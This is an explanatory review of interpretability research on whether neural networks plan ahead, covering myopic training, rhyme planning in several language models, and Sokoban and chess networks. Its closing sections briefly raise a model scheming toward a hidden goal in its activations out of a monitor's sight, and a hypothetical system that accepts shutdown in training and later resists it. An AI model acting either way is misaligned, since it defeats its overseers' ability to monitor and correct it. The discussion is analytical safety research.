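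In ordinary training, a mistake at the twentieth word also adjusts the computation at the tenth, so a model can learn to prepare. Wu and colleagues blocked these adjustments, so that training improved the computation at each word only for predicting the next one. They call this myopic training and measure pre-caching by the difference in loss:

$$\text{myopia gap} = \ell_{\text{myopic}} - \ell_{\text{ordinary}}$$

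The researchers first built an artificial task in which the answer often depends on the sines of the previous ten numbers. A small transformer can solve it by computing each sine when the number arrives and storing it for later. In one version, the loss was 0.003 with ordinary training and 1.03 with myopic training. Always answering zero gave a loss of 1.26. Transformers can therefore learn to pre-cache when a task requires it.

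On ordinary text, a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters did only slightly worse with myopic training (a loss of 3.40) than with ordinary training (3.28). The difference of 0.12 means the ordinary model typically gave the correct word about 13% more probability. The loss without access to earlier words was 5.33, so the myopic model kept most of the benefit of context.

Wu and colleagues then compared Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found that pre-caching became more important with size. They started with models that had already been trained in the ordinary way, because they had too little data to train the larger ones from scratch. This result could therefore partly reflect how well each model adapted to the change in training.

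Pre-caching also grows with size, but this doesn't confirm the results for articles. The "accountant" feature helps the model predict "an" immediately, so even myopic training would reward it. Wu and colleagues would count it as a breadcrumb, although it meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning. Conversely, a stored sine is pre-caching, but it doesn't represent any future output.

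## Planning a rhyme in language models of different sizes

The second line of a rhyming couplet has to make sense and rhyme with the first. A model could improvise, writing most of the line freely and looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word. Or it could choose the last word in advance and write towards it. This would be the same kind of planning as choosing "an" before "accountant", but over a whole line.

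### "Rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how one of the company's smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, continues a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's most likely second line is "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find improvisation. But when they traced the feature circuit behind "rabbit", important parts of it were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The circuit works roughly like this:

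1. The end of "grab it" activates features for that sound.
2. At the line break, these activate features for words that could end the next line, including "rabbit" and "habit".
3. The "rabbit" features activate features for comparisons, which help to produce the word "like". Later they help to produce "rabbit" itself.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The new line no longer contained a comparison, so the planned word had shaped the middle of the line as well as its end.

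In another test, the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green" that they had found in a different poem. They tried this edit at different tokens, one at a time, and it changed the last word only when made at the line break. They then added the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases. After a first line about boxes of books, for example, it described shelves of stories as "vibrant and green".

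This is strong evidence of planning. "Rabbit" and "habit" both rhyme with "grab it", so a model that had stored only the sound of the first line would not be expected to prepare a comparison for one word and not the other. But the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model of undisclosed size, so other researchers have looked for the mechanism in open models.

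### Qwen-3 models find the rhyme late

Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines on 43 topics. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% counting pairs that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page". Smaller models rhymed less often. For example, after "Two hearts entwined where vows take root", the 0.6-billion-parameter model ended its line with "sing", while the 14-billion-parameter model ended with "fruit".

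The rhyme seems to have little effect on how the larger models write the first part of the line. In one couplet, the first line ends in "stayed" and the model ends the second with "laid". About halfway through the second line, features that signal the approaching end of a line become active. They cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and bring forward features for the "-ayed" sound, which raise the score of "laid".

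Hanna and Ameisen tested this account by multiplying the features for an approaching line end by five near the start of the second line. All but the smallest model then rhymed more than two tokens early, and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When the researchers strongly suppressed the end-of-line features in the first line, the same models rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets they had rhymed correctly without the change.

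The researchers tried to change the planned rhyme by suppressing the original rhyme's features at the end of the first line and adding those from another couplet at seven times their usual strength. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is a reasonable success rate, since they rhyme only about 60% of the time without any edit, and it is good evidence of forward planning.

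The evidence for backward planning was much weaker. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the line the model wrote under steering, then had the model fill in the gap while still steering it. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both lines. Without steering, it completed the steered line with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, steering changed the words in the middle of the line more than random variation would, but the new words didn't suit the new rhyme any better.

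Some exceptions appeared over short distances. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was already active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen added features of this kind to the openings of children's stories. In the best case, about 10% of the 14-billion-parameter model's outputs were coherent and contained both the intended word and a phrase leading up to it. The share was lower in smaller models.

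### Steering the rhyme in 23 open models

Maar and colleagues also tested rhyming in their 23 models and found backward planning in all of them. They used ten groups of rhyming words, such as words that rhyme with "night". As in their question-answering test, they computed the steering vector as a difference between average activations, this time averaging over 85 first lines for each rhyme. They added this vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it.

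Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. Most models produced the target rhyme about as often as they produced a correct rhyme without steering. This is limited evidence of planning, because the vector makes the activation for a word like "brick" more like the activation for "rain", usually in an early layer. The model may then continue as if the first line had ended in "rain", and even a model that improvises would rhyme with that word.

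Steering at the line break is more informative because the line break has no sound of its own. Steering there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues took the second line that a model had written, deleted its last word, and had the model fill it in without the first line, which contained the word to rhyme with. One line began "And stood for years, enduring every", and the model had ended it with "trick" to rhyme with "brick". If the model had written the line to lead to that rhyme, it should still choose a word ending in "-ick" more often than chance. All the models returned to the intended rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering predicted the target rhyme about as strongly as ordinary lines predicted the original one.

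### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies tested Qwen-3 models, so a difference between model families can't be the whole explanation. The tests measure different things. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the steering in place, so the model still had information about which rhyme to produce. If that information largely determines the last word, a hint in the rest of the line will make little difference. In Maar and colleagues' test, the model has only the hint to go on.

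The two tests could also be biased in opposite directions. Backward planning could look more common than it is in Maar and colleagues' results, because a first line that ends in "night" often leads to a second line about stars or darkness, which suggests "light" or "bright" even if the model hasn't planned a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that their rules for identifying rhyme features missed many, so their steering may have been too incomplete to reshape the line.

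The two studies agree better on when the rhyme starts to matter. Maar and colleagues traced the effect of steering in Gemma2 9B to two attention heads, which read from the last word of the first line and the line break. In the "brick" couplet, they compared the scores of two possible endings, "sun and rain" and "every trick". The difference between the scores was −2.6 without steering and 5.48 with it. When they changed only the outputs of the two heads to match their values under steering, the difference was 4.61. The heads therefore account for

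$$\frac{4.61-(-2.6)}{5.48-(-2.6)} = 89\%$$

of the effect. The figure ranged from 59% to 93% in the four couplets they analysed.

These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they usually affect word choice only near the end of the second line. The Qwen-3 circuit also retrieves the rhyme late. The most likely explanation is that open models often adjust the last few words to fit a rhyme but seldom plan the whole line around it.

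### Information at the line break that most models don't use

*Where's the Plan?* compares 14 models from three families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. It uses probes trained to predict the last word of the second line from the activations at the line break, and compares them with probes that use the activations at the first token of the second line. If the line break has a special role, the line-break probes should be more accurate.

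In Gemma-3, the largest difference in accuracy at any layer grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 points at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the difference was indistinguishable from zero in models of up to 8 billion parameters but clear in the largest model of each family. In all three families, information about the coming rhyme therefore becomes more concentrated at the line break as models grow.

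The researchers then used activation patching to test whether the models use this information. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied activations from the "fear" prompt into the "fright" prompt and counted how often the model rhymed with "fear". In one successful case, the second line ended with "someone would appear". The table shows how often the rhyme changed when they replaced the activations in every layer at one position.

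| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3 27B depends substantially on the line break. In its early layers, the rhyme depends on the activation at the last word. Around layer 30, this effect drops sharply and the effect of the line break rises, peaking at 63% when the researchers replaced only layer 33. Llama-3.1 70B is more than twice as large and also has information about the rhyme at the line break, but replacing that information hardly ever changes the rhyme.

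So a representation can reappear in larger models without playing the same causal role. One possible reason is that attention heads copy information about the last word to the line break as part of gathering context in general. A probe at the line break can then predict the rhyme, even if later tokens get the same information directly from the last word.

### How Gemma-3 27B moves the rhyme

*Where's the Plan?* also identifies the attention heads that carry the rhyme to the line break in Gemma-3 27B. It ranks heads by how strongly they attend from the line break to the last word. Three of them gave at least 95% of their attention to that word. Replacing the output of any single head had no measurable effect, and replacing the top three together had almost none. Replacing the top five changed the rhyme in 46% of cases.

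The researchers then isolated the route more strictly with path patching. They ran the original prompt with only the last word's activation replaced and recorded the five heads' outputs at the line break. They then inserted those outputs into a second run in which everything else started out unchanged. The rhyme changed in 57% of cases, about 90% of the 63% rate they got by replacing the whole activation in layer 33. Patching random sets of heads had no effect.

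These patching results come from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples per pair. At layer 33, the success rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%, and the 95% confidence interval for the average is 48% to 78%. The contrast between models has more support, because the researchers repeated the comparison using steering vectors for ten rhyme groups. Steering at the line break in layers 30 to 40 of Gemma-3 27B produced the target rhyme 85–95% of the time, but it had no clear effect in Qwen3 32B or Llama-3.1 70B. They didn't repeat the analysis of the five heads across these rhyme groups, so other rhymes may depend on different heads.

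Even Gemma-3 27B doesn't need the line break to rhyme, because it can also get the rhyme from the last word. The model still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues prevented later tokens from attending to either one alone, but rhyming broke down when they blocked both. Its lines pointed most clearly to the intended rhyme when both were available.

Size alone doesn't predict which models use the line break. Steering at the line break works in Gemma2 9B, but patching there fails in the larger Gemma-3 12B and Llama-3.1 70B. Maar and colleagues found a related difference between two models of similar size. In Gemma2 9B, a feature for words that rhyme with "night" is also active at the line break after the first line, but not after the second, when the couplet is complete. Llama 3.1 8B has a similar feature for the words themselves, but it isn't especially active at the line break. These differences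 probably come from architecture or training, but nobody has identified the cause.

### Small models and a misleading replication

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the Claude 3.5 Haiku result in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Suppressing features for one rhyme and adding a feature for another worked at only one position in the prompt, which resembled the Haiku result. However, that position was almost always the last token before the rhyming word, not the line break. Random features also had their largest effects there, so the position indicates where an edit can most easily influence the next word and is little evidence about planning.

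These prompts ended just before the rhyme, so the models had no line to plan. Jacopin therefore ran a second test in which the prompt ended at the line break and the model had to write the whole line. The edit had a strong but brief effect. In one setup with Gemma 2 2B, the added word "around" became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples. The lines usually still ended as they might have without the edit. For example, "Around the beach he soon found out" keeps the original rhyme with "about".

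The results also show that a success rate can mislead. The number of lines ending in the target rhyme rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, but some of these lines merely repeated "around". Among lines that didn't contain the added word, the number ending in the target rhyme fell from 17 to zero.

A critic could reply that Jacopin steered with the wrong features. The Anthropic researchers found their features by tracing back from a completed rhyme, while Jacopin searched for features that directly promote rhyming words. Such features may make a model write a word immediately instead of planning to write it later.

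A further experiment avoids this problem because it doesn't use features. Jacopin took pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line and copied the whole activation at the following line break from one poem to the other, in every layer. Gemma 2 2B then used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the change, a difference that could easily be chance. The test could have detected a success rate as low as 1.4%. The activations at the line break did differ between the two poems, so they contained information about the word before it, but the model didn't use that information to choose the rhyme.

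This agrees with the results for small models in *Where's the Plan?*, and it doesn't conflict with the results of steering at the last word, which uses a different position. But it covers only one model, because Llama 3.2 1B rhymed too rarely on these poems to give a useful result.

### Planning a sound or planning a word

Most experiments on open models changed the rhyme sound, but the Haiku experiments changed a particular word. The difference matters because a model can copy the sound forward from the first line without having chosen any future word, much as a chess network can copy the position of a piece without having chosen a move.

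Maar and colleagues ran a small test of word-level planning in the two Gemma models that respond to steering at the line break. They gave the models a first line ending in "tight" and steered them towards one of two rhymes, "light" or "night". The probability of the target word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 points in Gemma3 27B. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for specific words may emerge as models get larger. Two models from different generations are not enough to establish a trend, and the steering vectors could also encode a topic, since first lines that suggest "night" tend to be about darkness.

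There is also some evidence from a larger Claude model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, returned to the carrot couplet with Claude Opus 4.6. They trained two language models together, one to turn an activation into a written description and the other to turn the description back into an activation. The description of the activation at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit.

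To test whether this information affected the rhyme, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the description. They converted both versions of the description back into activations and added the difference at the line break, in one layer. The edit worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One resulting line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Some lines were less coherent, such as one ending in "a mouse in a house of a cat".

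The line break therefore seems to play a causal role in a second, larger Claude model too. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested only one couplet, which had been public since 2025 and may have appeared in the model's training data. They also changed the carrot to cheese, so the edit could have altered the model's representation of the first line as well as its plan for the second. A first line about cheese would make a mouse more likely in the second even if the model had not planned a word.

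## What the mechanisms share, where they differ, and why size might change them

The table compares the planning mechanisms that researchers have traced in most detail.

| Network and size | What it represents | How the information moves | How it settles on one option | Tests for recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban agent DRC(3,3), 1.3 million parameters | Future pushes and steps, at the squares where they happen | Kernels extend routes from boxes and targets | Competing directions suppress each other | Four more seeds (weights); other depths, a ResNet and larger agents (mostly probes) |
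| Leela chess network, about 109 million | Landing squares of the third and sometimes fifth move | Attention heads link later landing squares to the first | Lines stay mostly separate until the output | One position in a second Leela network |
| Tree transformer, 1.2 million | Nodes between the goal and the root | Mostly one edge per layer, upward from the goal | Each node has one parent, so few choices arise | Similar attention patterns in other path-finders |
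| Qwen-3 writing "a" or "an", 14 billion | The coming noun | Noun features activate article features | The noun features favour one article | Five sizes in one family; looser tests in others |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku writing couplets, size undisclosed | Possible rhyming words, at the line break | Word features shape the line that follows | Unclear | One couplet in Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Gemma-3 writing couplets, 27 billion | The rhyme, at the line break | Five heads copy it from the end of the first line | Unclear | 14 models in three families; only this one relied heavily on the line break |

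Researchers compared the mechanism across seeds only in Sokoban, and only the Qwen-3 study followed one mechanism closely through several sizes of a single model family.

### Is there a common algorithm?

In the Sokoban and chess networks, the activations at a square contain information about what will happen there. Much of this similarity comes from the networks' layout. Both have a separate set of activations for each square, and Leela's output scores a move using only its starting and landing squares. Lin and colleagues found that in BT4, another Leela network, the features that matter most for a move become more concentrated on those two squares from layer to layer. A language model has no position for a word it hasn't written, so Qwen-3 represents "accountant" at the word before the article. Even on a grid, a network can store its plans differently. When the Sokoban architecture played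 Mini PacMan, researchers could not read directions well from single squares.

In every case, information about a later step affects an earlier choice, as the definition of planning requires. The tree transformer clearly works out the later step first and then works backward, while the Sokoban agent extends routes from both ends. In Leela, information passes from the third move's square to the first move's square, but the experiments don't show which move the network identified first.

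Transformers can also find a path without working backward. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to memorize the edges of one large star graph, in which separate branches leave a central node, and to write the paths to some of the branch ends. The transformers then found the paths to the other ends.

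One transformer learned vectors for the nodes of a graph that reflected how far apart the nodes were, even for nodes that had never appeared together in training. The transformer could therefore choose the first node of a path by its closeness to the goal instead of following the edges one by one. Because networks can solve the task this way, finding backward chaining in two of them is some evidence that they share an algorithm. But this alternative depends on memorizing a fixed graph, so a network that sees a new graph each time has fewer options.

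Competition between options is less widely shared. In the Sokoban agent, one direction suppresses another through specific weights. Leela may compare its candidate moves only when it converts their scores into probabilities, which any network with this kind of output does. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active together, but it isn't clear how the model chose between them.

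These resemblances are too loose to establish a common planning algorithm. A better test would look for a detail that a different algorithm would be unlikely to share. In the Sokoban agent, for example, a route that hits a wall fades from the blocked end back to the last junction, where another branch takes over. If a Sokoban transformer discarded routes in the same order, and disabling that process made it keep impossible routes, the case for a shared algorithm would be much stronger.

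### Cheaper improvements may come first

Researchers have several explanations for why larger language models might plan more, and more than one could be right. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn, so a model learns it only after it has exhausted easier ways to reduce its loss. The model has to represent the future word and also learn how that word should change the text before it, which differs from task to task.

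Suppose planning raises the probability of the correct word from 40% to 90%, but only at one word in 10,000. This lowers the loss by $\ln(0.9/0.4) = 0.81$ nats at that word, or about 0.00008 nats per word on average. A heuristic that raises the probability from 40% to 44% at one word in 20 lowers the average loss by about 0.005 nats per word, roughly 60 times as much. A small model would do better to use its limited capacity for the heuristic.

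The uneven results in Qwen-3 fit this account, since the 14-billion-parameter model plans for the right article but seldom for a whole rhyming line. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also found that how far ahead a model plans depends on the task. It measured how much the computation before a model's answer reveals about its later choices. This information faded within a few tokens on text from an artificial grammar but lasted longer on path-finding tasks.

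Small models also seem to give up little accuracy on the next word to prepare for later ones. Wu and colleagues trained a second GPT-2 model that received the original model's activations for earlier words and only had to predict the next word. Its loss was 3.26, compared with 3.28 for the original.

Preparation doesn't always involve planning, however. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained tiny models on children's stories and blocked the training signal that rewards preparation, which raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29. But even an induction circuit needs this signal, because an earlier position has to store information for a later one. The growth in preparation that Wu and colleagues found in larger models could therefore come partly from circuits that don't represent future words.

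Rofin and colleagues also found that, in Gemma 2 2B, features that mainly affected later words contributed less to a linear prediction of future words than features that mainly affected the next word. They consider this strong evidence that such predictions work because nearby words need similar features, not because the model plans. The result doesn't rule out planning in larger models. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the representation of an upcoming word in larger models, the article before it changed too.

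If this explanation is right, planning should appear first where it reduces the loss most, and a large model shouldn't be strictly necessary. A small language model trained on text with many more choices between "a" and "an" should learn to plan for them. The Sokoban agent is consistent with this, since it plans with only 1.3 million parameters on a task where a careless push can lose the level.

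### Training supplies the correct words

In ordinary training, a language model predicts each word from the correct words before it, even if it would have written different ones. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024) that this practice, called teacher forcing, can prevent a model from learning to plan.

In the star-graph experiments, the model has to write the whole path from the centre to the goal. Training reveals each correct node, so the model quickly learns a shortcut: looking up the one edge that leads to the next node. After that, only predicting the first node gives it a reason to learn the full search.

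That single signal is hard to learn from because an almost correct procedure gets no credit. Suppose the search takes five steps and the model could learn any of three operations at each step. Only one of the $3^5 = 243$ combinations reliably gives the right first node. With ten steps, the number of combinations rises to 59,049.

Transformers and Mamba models trained this way did no better than choosing a branch at random. When Bachmann and Nagarajan started a model on a randomly chosen branch, it almost always followed that branch to the end, even if the goal was elsewhere. When they removed the shortcut by replacing the revealed nodes with an uninformative token, models solved some of the easier graphs and learned the nodes nearest the goal first. Models also did much better when they wrote the path in reverse, since each step then had only one possible answer.

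Later experiments support the result but weaken the general conclusion. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), next-token training again failed on star graphs, while a model that also learned to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear solved every star graph tested. But in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) made the task learnable with teacher forcing by hiding or replacing some of the revealed nodes. He argues that the main difficulty is the lack of intermediate problems between looking up one edge and reconstructing a whole branch. His models still struggled as the graphs grew.

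The transformers that memorized a star graph are another exception, because they learned to find paths with ordinary next-token training. Trees may also be easier to learn from than stars. A revealed node in a tree can branch again, so the next step still requires information about the goal.

Next-token training can produce planning features indirectly. Rofin and colleagues point out that a model uses the same weights at every position, so a feature learned because it helps at one position can also become active at others. For example, a model might learn an "accountant" feature because it helps predict the word after "an". The feature could then also be active one word earlier, where it helps the model choose "an" over "a".

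Models of every size are trained with teacher forcing, so it explains why planning is weak better than why it grows with size. Hanna and Ameisen expect more pressure to plan in models that learn from their own outputs through reinforcement learning, because a bad early choice can make the rest of the output worse. Researchers could test this by comparing two models of the same size that differ only in whether they had reinforcement learning.

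### Too few layers to look ahead

A small network may also rely on heuristics because it has too few layers to work through a plan. If so, how far ahead it can plan should depend on the number of layers or repeated rounds of computation, and much less on width. Sokoban agents largely fit this prediction, since they gain from extra rounds and a two-layer agent does far worse without memory between moves.

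In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) gave language models extra sequential computation by feeding each model's activations back into it several times at selected points before it writes the next token. This substantially improved results on mazes, Sudoku and a logical-reasoning test. However, the method also trains each extra round to predict one of the upcoming tokens, so the gain could come from the new training signal as well as the added depth.

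A lack of depth probably doesn't explain why small language models fail to choose correctly between "a" and "an", because the circuit from "accountant" to "an" needs only a few steps. Adding layers to a small transformer didn't help with path-finding either, where difficulty in learning the task seems to limit the model more than depth does.

### Written reasoning as a substitute

A model that reasons in writing can write one step of a plan and read it back before working out the next. On the reversed star graphs, for example, the model writes the node before the goal, then the node before that, so it never has to hold the whole route in its activations. Bachmann and Nagarajan also cite theoretical work showing that written steps increase what a transformer can compute, and that some tasks become learnable when the training text includes each step.

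Written reasoning could make planning circuits less important in larger models, even as the models get better at planning. If it does, then of two models of the same size, the one that learned to rely more on written reasoning should do worse when it has to answer immediately. Current evidence shows that written reasoning helps with planning tasks, but not that it replaces planning in the activations.

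Written reasoning may not completely replace planning within a single pass. The model still chooses each word in a single pass, and it may need to plan where a sentence or an argument is going. The written text also doesn't have to contain all of the computation. In a multiplication task, Wu and colleagues found evidence that models can use the positions of meaningless filler tokens to prepare an answer. Comparing a small network with a large model therefore requires looking both within a single pass and across the tokens the model writes. A procedure that takes six layers in the small network might take six written steps in the large one.

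### Learned optimisers

If planning circuits recurred across model sizes and training methods, internal search would look like a common result of training, which would make the concern about learned optimisers (mesa-optimisers) more plausible.

Finding the same circuit in a larger model would reveal much less about the model's objectives. The tree transformer receives its goal in the prompt, whereas the Sokoban agent's tendency to push boxes onto targets is built into its weights. Two networks could use the same planning mechanism for different goals. A familiar circuit would still help researchers look for the goal. In a network that works backward, for example, the goal should be present where the search begins.

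Hanna and Ameisen note that planning in the activations could let a model scheme, or work towards a hidden goal, without writing anything a monitor could read. They found little complex planning in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters.

### The sharp left turn

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, argues that an AI system's capabilities may at some point generalize abruptly while its alignment does not, which he calls a "sharp left turn". In his view, many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so training pulls systems towards general competence, but nothing pulls them as strongly towards the goals developers want. A system might accept being shut down throughout training, then resist once it becomes capable enough to see that shutdown would interfere with its other goals.

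Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more surviving descendants, but people did not adopt that as their goal, and they invented contraception once they understood reproduction.

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes reviews the dispute over this analogy. One critic, Quintin Pope, argues that humans advanced so quickly because they could pass on far more ideas than other animals. Language models already learn from human ideas, so Pope doesn't expect a similar jump. Byrnes replies that progress also requires selecting good ideas and building on them without limit, and that an AI system that gained those abilities could move far beyond what people had taught it.

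Universal planning circuits would support one part of Soares's argument, that different kinds of training lead to similar ways of thinking. They wouldn't show that the change is abrupt or that alignment fails. The language-model results suggest gradual, uneven growth, with separate mechanisms for articles and rhymes. Soares says that passing certain capability thresholds without a sharp turn might change his view, but he surely means capabilities far more advanced than choosing "an" correctly.

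The small networks can't test the scenario well because their competence usually fails first when conditions differ from training. The Sokoban agent, for example, failed on some large boards until researchers strengthened its weights, and it then still pushed boxes onto targets. Its capability extended further without its goal changing, but it has no other goal that could conflict with this one.

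### How much to infer from small networks

Small networks are the best place to find out exactly how a planning mechanism can work, because researchers can trace individual weights, retrain the network with new seeds and compare its answers with known solutions. The results can be specific enough to repair a failure, as when Taufeeque and colleagues extended the Sokoban agent's range. Some mechanisms also seem to carry over. Hanna and Ameisen cite earlier research in which circuits for combining facts looked similar in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and a much more capable Claude model.

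But Barez and colleagues warn that if models share only general algorithms, detailed findings may depend on the model family and task. Research methods may not carry over from one task to another either. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports that methods based on directions in the residual stream worked for factual recall but failed for planning in the same model. Some small models also lack the mechanism, so studying only the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model would have revealed very little about how the 14-billion-parameter one chooses "an".

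A small network is therefore most useful when it resembles the large one in architecture, training and task, and can already do some of the planning in question. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3 models meet these conditions, so they are good guides to the 14-billion-parameter model. The Sokoban agent is a poor guide to what a language model does, but it can suggest hypotheses, such as that a failed plan fades starting at the blocked end. Researchers would have to test any such hypothesis in the larger model.
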